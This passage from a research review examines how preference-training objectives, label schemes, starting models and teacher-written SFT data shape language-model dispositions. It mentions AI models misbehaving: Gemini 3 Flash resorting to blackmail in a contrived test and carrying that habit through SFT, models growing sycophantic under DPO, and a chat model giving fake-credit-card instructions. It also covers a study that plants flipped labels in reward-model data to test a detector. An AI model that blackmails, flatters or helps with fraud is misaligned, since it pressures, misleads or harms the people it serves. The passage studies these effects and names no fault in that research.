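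The changes had large effects. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a baseline's, ORPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1% once SFT had its own stage. DPO scored 23.4%, so ORPO in its original form would have looked like a much weaker objective than DPO. On a summarisation task, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43 percentage points.

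With these differences removed, the clearest remaining division was between pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between two scores, and pointwise losses, which do not. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores, simple versions are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

Suppose the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. The pairwise loss pushes the winner up and the loser down by 0.12 each, and the pointwise loss does the same by 0.27 each. Now add 2 to both scores, so the winner has 3 and the loser 1. The pairwise pushes stay at 0.12 because the gap is the same. The pointwise loss now pushes the winner up by only 0.05 and the loser down by 0.73, which lowers the average score for the prompt.

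With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses had win rates between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The four pointwise losses had win rates between 13.5% and 17.3%, and the SFT model scored 2.6%. The team tested whether this division separated the results better than the 69 other ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. The p-value was 0.014, or 1 in 70, the smallest this test can give. Scoring answers by their odds rather than by comparison with a reference model made no consistent difference.

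### Easy tasks, hard tasks and prompt averages

The division largely disappeared in other settings. On the summarisation task, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%, and ASFT had 87%. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the harder general-purpose data, all eight performed similarly and the tests gave mixed results. The division appeared at intermediate difficulty, where the task was neither easy enough for the model to score near its maximum nor far beyond its ability.

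Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of the model's capacity to change each prompt's average score. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it can't learn the difficult pairs under either kind of loss. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, the capacity used for averages could have gone toward ranking difficult pairs correctly. Small controlled experiments support this account, but the team leaves open whether removing a prompt's average bias is useful in itself.

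That question matters for dispositions because raising or lowering both scores together can move probability to or from answers that nobody compared. Pointwise losses control this movement more directly than pairwise ones, so they might leave a different share of neutral answers after training on pairs like those of Bhatia and colleagues, even if both kinds of loss favoured the same side equally. The experiments measure win rates and performance on mathematics, so they do not test this.

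In a smaller comparison, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using the same mixture of general and safety data. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual, and PPO and DPO were the safest. PPO best balanced keeping answers short with offering constructive alternatives when it refused a harmful request.

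These rankings do not follow the pairwise–pointwise division, because KTO trains on ratings of single answers and DPO trains on comparisons between answers. A single quality score would also hide the different profiles. The language model that judged the answers agreed with people in 98% of cases on safety but only 63% on conciseness, so the finding about short answers is much less reliable.

### When the labels change as well

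In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied both the human feedback and the training method. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each answer received about three ratings on a five-point scale, and raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

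The team fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Other developers had already altered most of them to remove refusals. GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' answers. The first three rows below all use DPO and differ only in the feedback. Except where a row compares two groups, the figures are changes from the model before fine-tuning, on scales from 0 to 1.

| What varied | Measure | Pooled effect |
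|---|---|---|
| Rater group | Emotional awareness | Liberal minus conservative 0.049; White minus Black 0.046 |
| | Toxicity | Female minus male −0.035 |
| Rating scale | Toxicity | Five-point −0.242; three-point −0.225; binary −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Toxicity | All ratings −0.242; average −0.229; majority −0.158; one at random −0.146; unanimous only −0.039 |
| Training method | Toxicity | DPO −0.159; GRPO −0.020 |
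| | Emotional awareness | DPO 0.084; GRPO 0.029 |

Switching between a five-point and a binary rating scale changed toxicity by 0.044, slightly more than switching between female and male raters. Dispositions that look like the values of a particular group may therefore depend as much on the rating scale as on who the raters were.

Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement contains useful information, which is lost when developers train only on the majority's view. The averaging result supports this, since averaging gives one rating per answer and works nearly as well as keeping every rating. But the unanimous condition keeps only about 15% of the answers, so its weak effect may be mostly due to a lack of data. The binary scale also discards neutral ratings. And with about three raters per answer, ratings will often tie for most frequent, and the team broke ties at random. This probably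 helps explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random.

Training on one quality also affected others. Training only on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, close to the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. An evaluator trying to explain why a model became more empathetic might therefore find no empathy labels in its training data.

### Pairs for DPO, numbers for GRPO

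The contrast between DPO and GRPO does not isolate the objective, because the two methods received different data. According to an extended version of the paper (2025), DPO trained on pairs in which the higher-rated answer won. For GRPO, each rating became a reward of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. GRPO then subtracted the average reward of a group of answers and divided by the group's standard deviation.

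Both conversions discard information about how much better one answer was rated than another. A pair records only which answer had the higher rating. GRPO's scaling removes the size of the differences within a group, so the best of four answers scores 1.73 whether the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 or 0, 0, 0 and 1.

The methods also train on different texts. DPO trains on answers that raters saw, all of which came from one 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO normally samples new answers from the model being trained, which no one has rated. Its result therefore depends on how the ratings generalize to new text as well as on the objective.

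On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the seven GRPO models also scored only 0 to 0.2 percentage points above their starting models. The DPO models trained on the same two qualities moved by as much as 2.2 points, some up and some down. These questions don't measure toxicity, but the small changes suggest that GRPO barely updated the models. The eightfold difference in toxicity reduction may reflect how much each method changed the models more than which values it tends to teach.

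A cleaner test would be to train a reward model on the DPO pairs, use it to score GRPO's samples, and then compare models that had moved equally far from their starting points. Shi and colleagues' experiment with a truthful judge came closer to this, since it used the same comparisons for both losses.

### How far the studies conflict

The three main studies appear to disagree, but their experiments overlap very little. Bhatia and colleagues find large differences between objectives, Gorbatovski and colleagues find that most differences disappear after tuning, and Ali and colleagues find that DPO greatly outperforms GRPO. *Value Drifts* uses pairwise losses for DPO, SimPO and PPO's reward model, so it cannot compare pairwise with pointwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues train only on fixed pairs, so their results do not cover PPO or GRPO.

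Only DPO and SimPO appear in both of those studies. After tuning, their ArenaHard win rates with the 8-billion-parameter model were 19.0% and 21.5%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Without equal tuning, their effects on support for immigration were 0.53 and 0.15. These results are compatible, because two models can win equally often while taking different stances. Repeating the immigration experiment with the same learning-rate search for both methods would show whether the stance gap is an artifact of the objective. If DPO and SimPO models equally far from the starting model still took different stances, the learning rate would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

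The evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning changes values less than DPO. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that it does, as do those of Bhatia and colleagues for models that started from WildChat. But when training started from Alpaca, PPO moved the model further toward opposition than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics, even though PPO's learning rate was 20 times lower. If those figures are correct, the effect of changing the objective depends on the starting model, so a ranking of methods from one starting model may not hold for another.

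## How much comes from the comparisons, and how much from the model before them?

The effect of changing the objective depended on whether the models started from WildChat or Alpaca. A disposition in a finished model may therefore come from the comparisons, from what the starting model had already learned, or from both. Some researchers look for patterns in the judges' choices and test whether reward models learn them. Others train different starting models on the same choices and measure which differences remain.

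### What judges reward

An evaluator can begin by looking for features that winning answers share. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert both answers in a comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference using about four features from a fixed list of 32. A language model puts each feature into words, and a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

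They examined seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
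| PRISM | States firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators favour refusing dangerous requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and how readily the resulting model refuses may depend on the proportions.

These results are correlations. Movva and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether a feature caused the annotators' choices, but that a model can learn the feature either way. For example, if accurate answers tend to use headings, a reward model may come to reward headings. The features still predict the choices well, with about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a reward model achieves on the same choices. An evaluator who relies only on the list of features will miss whatever else the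 reward model uses to predict them.

The method also works before anyone has labelled the data, because the first steps use only the texts. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differ more in content. If both answers in every pair take the same position on religion, the labels cannot record a preference about it. Training might still change the model's position on religion. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, sycophancy rose even though the data contained no examples of it.

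*Feedback Forensics* (2025) starts from a list of named personality traits instead. Annotators rewarded verbosity in all three of its datasets, with a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general LMArena data. The strength for politeness was 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM but only 0.01 in LMArena. So a model could have learned verbosity from any of these datasets, but it is unlikely to have learned politeness from LMArena.

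### Adding one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to a feature itself by editing that feature in an answer and seeing whether the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, removes side effects common to all rewriting. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

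All four reward models had trained on Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of cases, about as often as the new judges preferred it. They scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of cases, while the judges preferred it in only 20.9%. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of cases, while the judges preferred it in 33.7%. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for the judges and +0.36 for the reward models.

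Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in the training data into strong preferences. Part of this apparent exaggeration may come from how they count. Suppose lists won 65.5% of the time regardless of what else differed. A Bradley–Terry fit would give lists a bonus of log(65.5/34.5), or 0.64 points. On a pair that differed in nothing else, the list version would then score higher every time, even though the fit had learned the 65.5% exactly. A figure of 89.5% therefore doesn't prove that the reward models exaggerated the imbalance.

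The reward models' 47.5% on jargon is closer to the 54.4% in their training labels than to the new judges' 20.9%, so the disagreement may instead come mostly from differences between the original labelers and the new judges, or between the kinds of text they judged. Jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, but in the edited answers it comes with nothing else, which makes it easier to notice and dislike.

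GPT-4o changed one feature at a time, as far as a rewriting prompt allows, so the edits are good evidence that these features raise or lower scores. The edits do not show where the reward models learned to respond this way. It may have come from the comparisons or from the language models that developers turned into reward models.

The team then added comparisons designed to discourage each feature. They took training pairs in which neither answer had it, asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and left the label alone. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for lists and jargon, had these effects:

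| Feature | Change in how often the reward models scored it higher (points) | Change in disagreement with the human majority (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

With 100 pairs per feature, the uncertainty is large. The 95% intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero in both columns. The interval for length excludes zero only in the first column, and those for lists and sycophancy include zero in both. The reward models' general benchmark scores barely moved. So 750 to 1,000 well-chosen comparisons can change how a reward model scores at least three of the features. But the experiment doesn't prove that the original comparisons were responsible for the original scoring, because new comparisons could also override a tendency that came from the base model.

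### Tracing a score back to single labels

Testing every suspicious label by retraining would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result from gradients. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to a reward model with weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i;\theta)$$

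Here $\ell(d_i;\theta)$ is the loss on one comparison, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the loss on a small validation set that the evaluator chooses. The result estimates how fast the validation loss would change if comparison $d_i$ counted slightly more in training. A positive value means the comparison hurts performance on that validation set. An evaluator who suspects a length bias would fill the validation set with pairs in which a short, helpful answer was preferred.

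The team planted errors in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one version they switched 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and in another 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. A switched label received a higher influence value than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other detectors that rank examples by a score reached about 60%.

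Even with an 80% success rate on such pairs of labels, the method raises many false alarms because planted labels are rare. If both groups' influence values followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the planted length labels would also flag more than three untouched labels for each one. But some of those untouched labels would be real errors. When the team applied the method to the original data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

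An influence value predicts a causal effect. Min and colleagues use a fast approximation of $H^{-1}$, which is infeasible to check against the exact value for models of this size. When they reversed the labels of harmful comparisons and retrained the model, its accuracy improved, but they measured accuracy on the same kind of validation pairs they had used to find those labels. The choice of validation set matters a great deal, since the success rate fell to 62% with examples from a different dataset.

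The formula also describes a small change to a single comparison. When thousands of comparisons support the same habit, each can have a tiny influence even though together they determine the result. This may help explain why sycophancy did not fall when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs.

Movva and colleagues provide more direct evidence that labels can cause a disposition. They used their feature for refusals to find harmful examples in LMArena and relabelled them. Relabelling improved safety on a reward-model benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance. The texts stayed the same, so the improvement depends on the labels.

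Labels can give a model a disposition that doesn't reflect what anyone values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency followed a pattern and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. So even if an evaluator traces a model's caution to its labels, that caution may reflect how the annotators' questions were worded.

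### Llama and Gemma, trained alike

A reward model starts out as a language model, and Christian and colleagues measured how much of the original remains. They had ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in various wordings. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency (individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "friends").

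For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is medium by the usual convention. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

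Public reward models also differ in who trained them and on what data, so the team trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings, including the learning rate and two passes through the data. They trained one pair of models on Skywork and four other pairs on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

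The gap appeared again, and in the Skywork run it was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stopped narrowing, with more than half of the training left. Across the separate runs, the size of the gap depended on the number of comparisons but little on their source. Christian and colleagues estimate that offsetting the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Many experiments, including those of Bhatia and colleagues, use fewer.

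Even 100,000 comparisons did not always close the gap between reward models built on different language models. Those built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned toward communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. Their gap from the other two families remained at the largest data size, and in the Skywork run it seemed to widen. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had added a term to the loss that preserves the language model's ability to write. The term may also have preserved the model's leanings, so the objective, as well as the starting model, may have contributed to the difference.

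The paper traces the difference to pretraining, but its controlled runs don't test that. The instruction-tuned models had already been through their developers' own SFT and preference training. Pretraining is a likely source because the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. A causal test would require changing the pretraining data.

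The measurement may also exaggerate how well these leanings persist through training. Preference datasets contain mostly full-length answers, so they provide little direct evidence about whether "Freedom" is a better one-word reply than "Love". Where the comparisons don't determine a score, the network generalises from what it learned earlier. A test on long answers like those the judges compared might show a smaller gap. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is still much shorter than a typical answer.

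### Family resemblance

A reward model can also favour answers from language models in its own family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (an open family derived from Llama) rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Some of the eight write better answers than others, so the researchers compared the reward models' rankings with one another. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family slightly higher than the other groups did.

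This lean persisted when the team looked separately at reward models trained on Skywork and on Tulu's preference data. The data also had its own effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, some of which contain answers by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more, regardless of their base model.

The same project trained reward models on different combinations of starting model and dataset, then tested how often each one picked the correct answer out of four. These are the best results for each combination.

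| Starting model | Factuality: Tulu data / Skywork data | Staying on topic: Tulu / Skywork | Mathematics: Tulu / Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3% / 62.9% | 71.3% / 93.7% | 62.3% / 60.7% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4% / 62.5% | 76.2% / 92.3% | 63.9% / 66.7% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1% / 60.6% | 76.0% / 83.4% | 64.5% / 71.6% |

For factuality, changing the data moved the result by 9 to 13 points, and changing the starting model moved it by at most 6. In mathematics, however, the Qwen-based model beat the Tulu-based one by 11 points with Skywork data but by only 2 with Tulu data. How much each source contributes depends on the skill being tested and on the other source, so no single percentage would describe the data's share.

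A starting model can influence the result of reinforcement learning both through the model being trained, whose leanings the KL anchor preserves, and through the reward model. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models. Two of these had learned from the same Tulu comparisons with the same learning rate and number of passes. The one built on Tulu 8B SFT raised the average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 59.5. The one built on Llama 8B Instruct raised it only to 56.4, although it scored nine points higher on the reward-model benchmark. Both starting models descend from the same pretrained Llama, so the difference must come from later training. These scores measure ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether dispositions pass from the reward model to the trained model in the same way.

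### Two models, two datasets, two methods

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the starting model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), the comparisons (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and the training method (DPO or PPO) in one experiment, giving eight combinations. Each run began with one pass of SFT on the winning answers, followed by one pass of preference training.

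The test concerned politeness. In a typical scenario, a friend asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately thinks it deserves one star out of five. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula from cognitive science to the choices:

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\mathrm{inf}}U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}}U_{\mathrm{pre}}\,]\big)$$

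The phrase is $u$ and the speaker's true opinion is $s$. The three $U$ terms measure how well the phrase conveys the opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. That balance, $\varphi$, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The fitted weights $\omega$ describe the trade-off behind the model's choices, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the choices follow that trade-off.

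Qwen put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did, with both datasets and both methods. The comparisons also had an effect, with UltraFeedback leading to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training, and the two models never converged. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the dataset or the method.

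The PPO runs can't fully support that ranking. They all used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both datasets. Switching from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF therefore changed the prompts and the preceding SFT, but not the reward model. The judges' choices in a particular dataset could influence the model only by determining which answers it imitated during SFT. This design is part of the reason the difference between datasets is small under PPO.

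ArmoRM's developers built it on Llama 3. If reward models keep some of their base model's leanings, the Qwen runs picked up some of Llama's through the reward. One result fits a shared influence. Under PPO, $\varphi$ ended near 0.7 for all four combinations of starting model and dataset. Under DPO, which used no reward model, Qwen's $\varphi$ rose almost to 1 while Llama's stayed lower. An evaluator might attribute the agreement under PPO to the algorithm, but a shared reward model would also produce it.

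The DPO runs are a cleaner test of the comparisons because they train the model directly on each dataset's labels, and in these runs the datasets did differ more in their effect on social weight. But the runs also include SFT on the winning answers, so some of each dataset's effect comes from imitation.

Whether the starting model outweighs the comparisons depends on which models and which comparisons the researchers choose. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are alike in rewarding helpful answers in a pleasant tone. But when Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on their pairs, sycophancy almost disappeared, and few changes of starting model would have as large an effect.

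### Models that never had preference training

If the starting model matters this much, some dispositions might not need preference training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran only SFT on the pretrained versions, using Gemini's usual data, and compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

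The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also checked for unwanted behaviour on 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only models closely resembled the production models in all of these checks, which the team had not expected. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The later stages clearly matter in Olmo 3, which DPO made much more sycophantic.

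Gemini's safety-related dispositions may owe little to preferences or to any reward, but that depends on who wrote the SFT data. Developers now often use an existing model, called the teacher, to write the example answers, and the teacher has usually been through preference training or reinforcement learning.

The same team at Google DeepMind found strong evidence of such transfer when it investigated why filtering SFT data so often fails. It studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly says its answers are wrong. The researchers trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, each time with answers from a different source. The confusion about dates and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely went away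 when they came from Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or Olmo's original teachers. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the source of the answers.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the date confusion, and doing the opposite removed it. Swapping the answers to role-play prompts, about 5% of the total, had the same effect on blackmail. Yet deleting those prompts from the Gemini-written data changed almost nothing. Deletion leaves thousands of other Gemini answers in place, and the model seems able to learn the habit from these. Replacing the answers gives the model different examples to follow when dates or role-play come up.

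Even after a filter removes every example that displays a disposition, the remaining answers can be enough to sustain it. This happened with date confusion and blackmail, so an evaluator who attributed either one to pretraining because the filter failed would have been wrong.

### Can an objective be inherited?

Suppose a teacher has learned from the panel that prefers A to B by 70 to 30, starting from a neutral model with $\beta = 1$. At the optimum it gives A 70% of the time. A new model that imitates the teacher perfectly during SFT also gives A 70% of the time, without having seen a single comparison. If its developers then train it on the same panel's choices with the same $\beta$, the odds grow by the same factor again:

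$$\frac{70}{30} \times \frac{70}{30} \approx 5.4$$

The second model gives A 84% of the time, and a third would give it 93% of the time, although nobody changed the labels and each developer used a setting that would reproduce the panel's split from a neutral start. Three rounds of this training have the same result as one round with a third of the original $\beta$.

The effect of a teacher's weak anchor would carry over in the same way. If $\beta = 0.25$ had pushed the teacher to 96.7%, its imitator would start preference training there. An evaluator who repeated only the imitator's preference training with different objectives would find A far ahead every time, and would probably attribute the lean to the SFT data. That would be correct but incomplete, because the lean in the SFT data would itself be an artifact of the teacher's objective.

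In practice, models imitate imperfectly, and developers usually collect new comparisons for each generation, so the numbers show only what is possible. In the Gemini experiments, the trained models' scores moved in the same direction as their teachers' scores, but by different amounts. The trained models were less confused about dates than their teacher and more inclined to blackmail.

Such inheritance is often possible, though. Both SFT datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, WildChat and Alpaca, consist of answers by OpenAI models that had already been through preference training. Olmo 3's Think data came from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had been through reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on this data removed more of the variety in Olmo 3's answers than any later stage did. Some of that loss may have begun with the teachers' own answers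 becoming less varied.

No experiment described here separates the effect of a teacher's objective from the effects of the rest of its training. Replacing Gemini with Kimi as the teacher changes the pretraining data, the comparisons and the objective together. A direct test would train two teachers from the same starting model on the same comparisons but with different objectives, have both answer the same prompts, and fine-tune two identical students, one on each teacher's answers. If the students differed in the same way as their teachers, the difference would have come from the teachers' objectives, even though neither student was trained on them.

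## What can be learned from a finished model without retraining it?

Most of the experiments so far repeat some part of training with one thing changed. An evaluator outside the company that built the model often can't do this, because the comparisons are private or the training costs too much. The evaluator may still have the finished model, and perhaps its reference model, its internal activations or some training checkpoints.

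### Reading a reward from two models

An evaluator who has access to the probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model can compute the log-ratio $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for any answer. This is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$, and computing it requires neither the comparisons nor the reward model.

But the log-ratio can be calculated for any pair of models. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, for any two models some reward function would turn one into the other. They use this to compare Llama with Gemma, although neither was built from the other. The log-ratio therefore expresses the difference between two models as a reward, but gives no evidence that a reward or a judge produced that difference.

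Rare tokens cause a practical problem. A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that it would never produce in reply to a given question. When these tiny probabilities change by a large factor, the log-ratio is large too. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

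Here $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ is its probability under the second. The table shows the effect on four possible one-word answers, using invented probabilities.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 20% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Courage | 0.1% | 1% | 2.30 | 0.013 |
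| A stray symbol | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw log-ratio ranks the stray symbol far above everything else, while the weighted score puts it close to zero. But the weighting can also reverse the order of implied rewards. Training multiplied the probability of "Courage" by ten and that of "Freedom" by only three, so "Courage" has the higher implied reward, but its weighted score is much lower. The weighted score is good for finding the answers that changed most visibly, but the evaluator needs the raw ratio to estimate how strongly training favoured an answer.

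To validate the score, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on nine held-out prompts, using the weighted score and seven alternatives. When the prompts had the same chat format as in training, four of the eight measures, including the weighted score, put all ten words in their top ten. When the format differed, the weighted score tied for best with a version that weights by the second model's probability alone. The team preferred the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

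This was an easy test, because 50 passes through 360 training examples had made the model answer every held-out prompt with one of the ten words. The score also recovered an "implicit reward" when the team made the change with SFT, without any comparisons or KL anchor. An evaluator who found those ten words at the top of the list would therefore know what had changed, but not which kind of training had changed it.

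### Imitating a different β

The same two models allow an evaluator to estimate what a stronger or weaker anchor would have done. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the exact solution of the KL-anchored objective. Dividing $\beta$ by a number $\lambda$ raises the exponential of the score to the power $\lambda$, and the log-ratio of the two models already supplies that exponential, up to a constant. So the optimum for $\beta/\lambda$ is

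$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained model, and a larger $\lambda$ imitates a weaker anchor.

Suppose a finished model gives answer A 96.7% of the time, its reference model gives it 50% of the time, and the developer trained with $\beta = 0.25$. Setting $\lambda = 0.25$ simulates training with $\beta = 1$ and lowers the rate of A to 70%. The evaluator has then recovered the judges' split from the earlier example without training anything.

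The formula is impractical for long answers because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues instead blend the two models one token at a time, adding their logits (the raw numbers that a model converts into next-token probabilities) with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. This is an approximation, because in the exact blend the probability of a first word depends on all the answers it could lead to, which the token-by-token method ignores. Running both models also doubles the memory and computation needed to generate text.

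The approximation gave results similar to real retraining in the team's tests. In one test, a small model earned reward only for summaries whose length fell in a set range, and the blended and retrained models produced similar lengths. In another, the team trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with $\beta = 0.1$, then used blending to imitate values of $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.01. The blended models' win rates generally agreed with those of models retrained at each value. At high $\lambda$ the text can become incoherent. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$, a firm warning at $\lambda = 1$, and a partly garbled warning at $\lambda = 10$.

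These tests used win rates and lengths, and nobody has shown that blending predicts a retrained model's political stance as well as it predicts those. The calculation also assumes that the trained model reached its optimum. If training in the example had stopped when the model gave A 80% of the time, the blend at $\lambda = 0.25$ would give 59%, and the evaluator would conclude that the judges were almost evenly divided.

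Blending also cannot test whether the anchor behaves as the formula predicts, because the formula always moves the blend further from the reference model as $\lambda$ grows. Bhatia and colleagues reported that a smaller $\beta$ kept their DPO models closer to the reference model, and blending could neither confirm nor refute that. Two models that differ only by SFT will also blend smoothly, although no anchor was involved. Blending does provide an estimate, with little compute, of how sensitive a disposition would be to $\beta$ if the standard theory held. A developer can use that estimate to choose which values of $\beta$ are worth retraining at.

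### Traces in the activations

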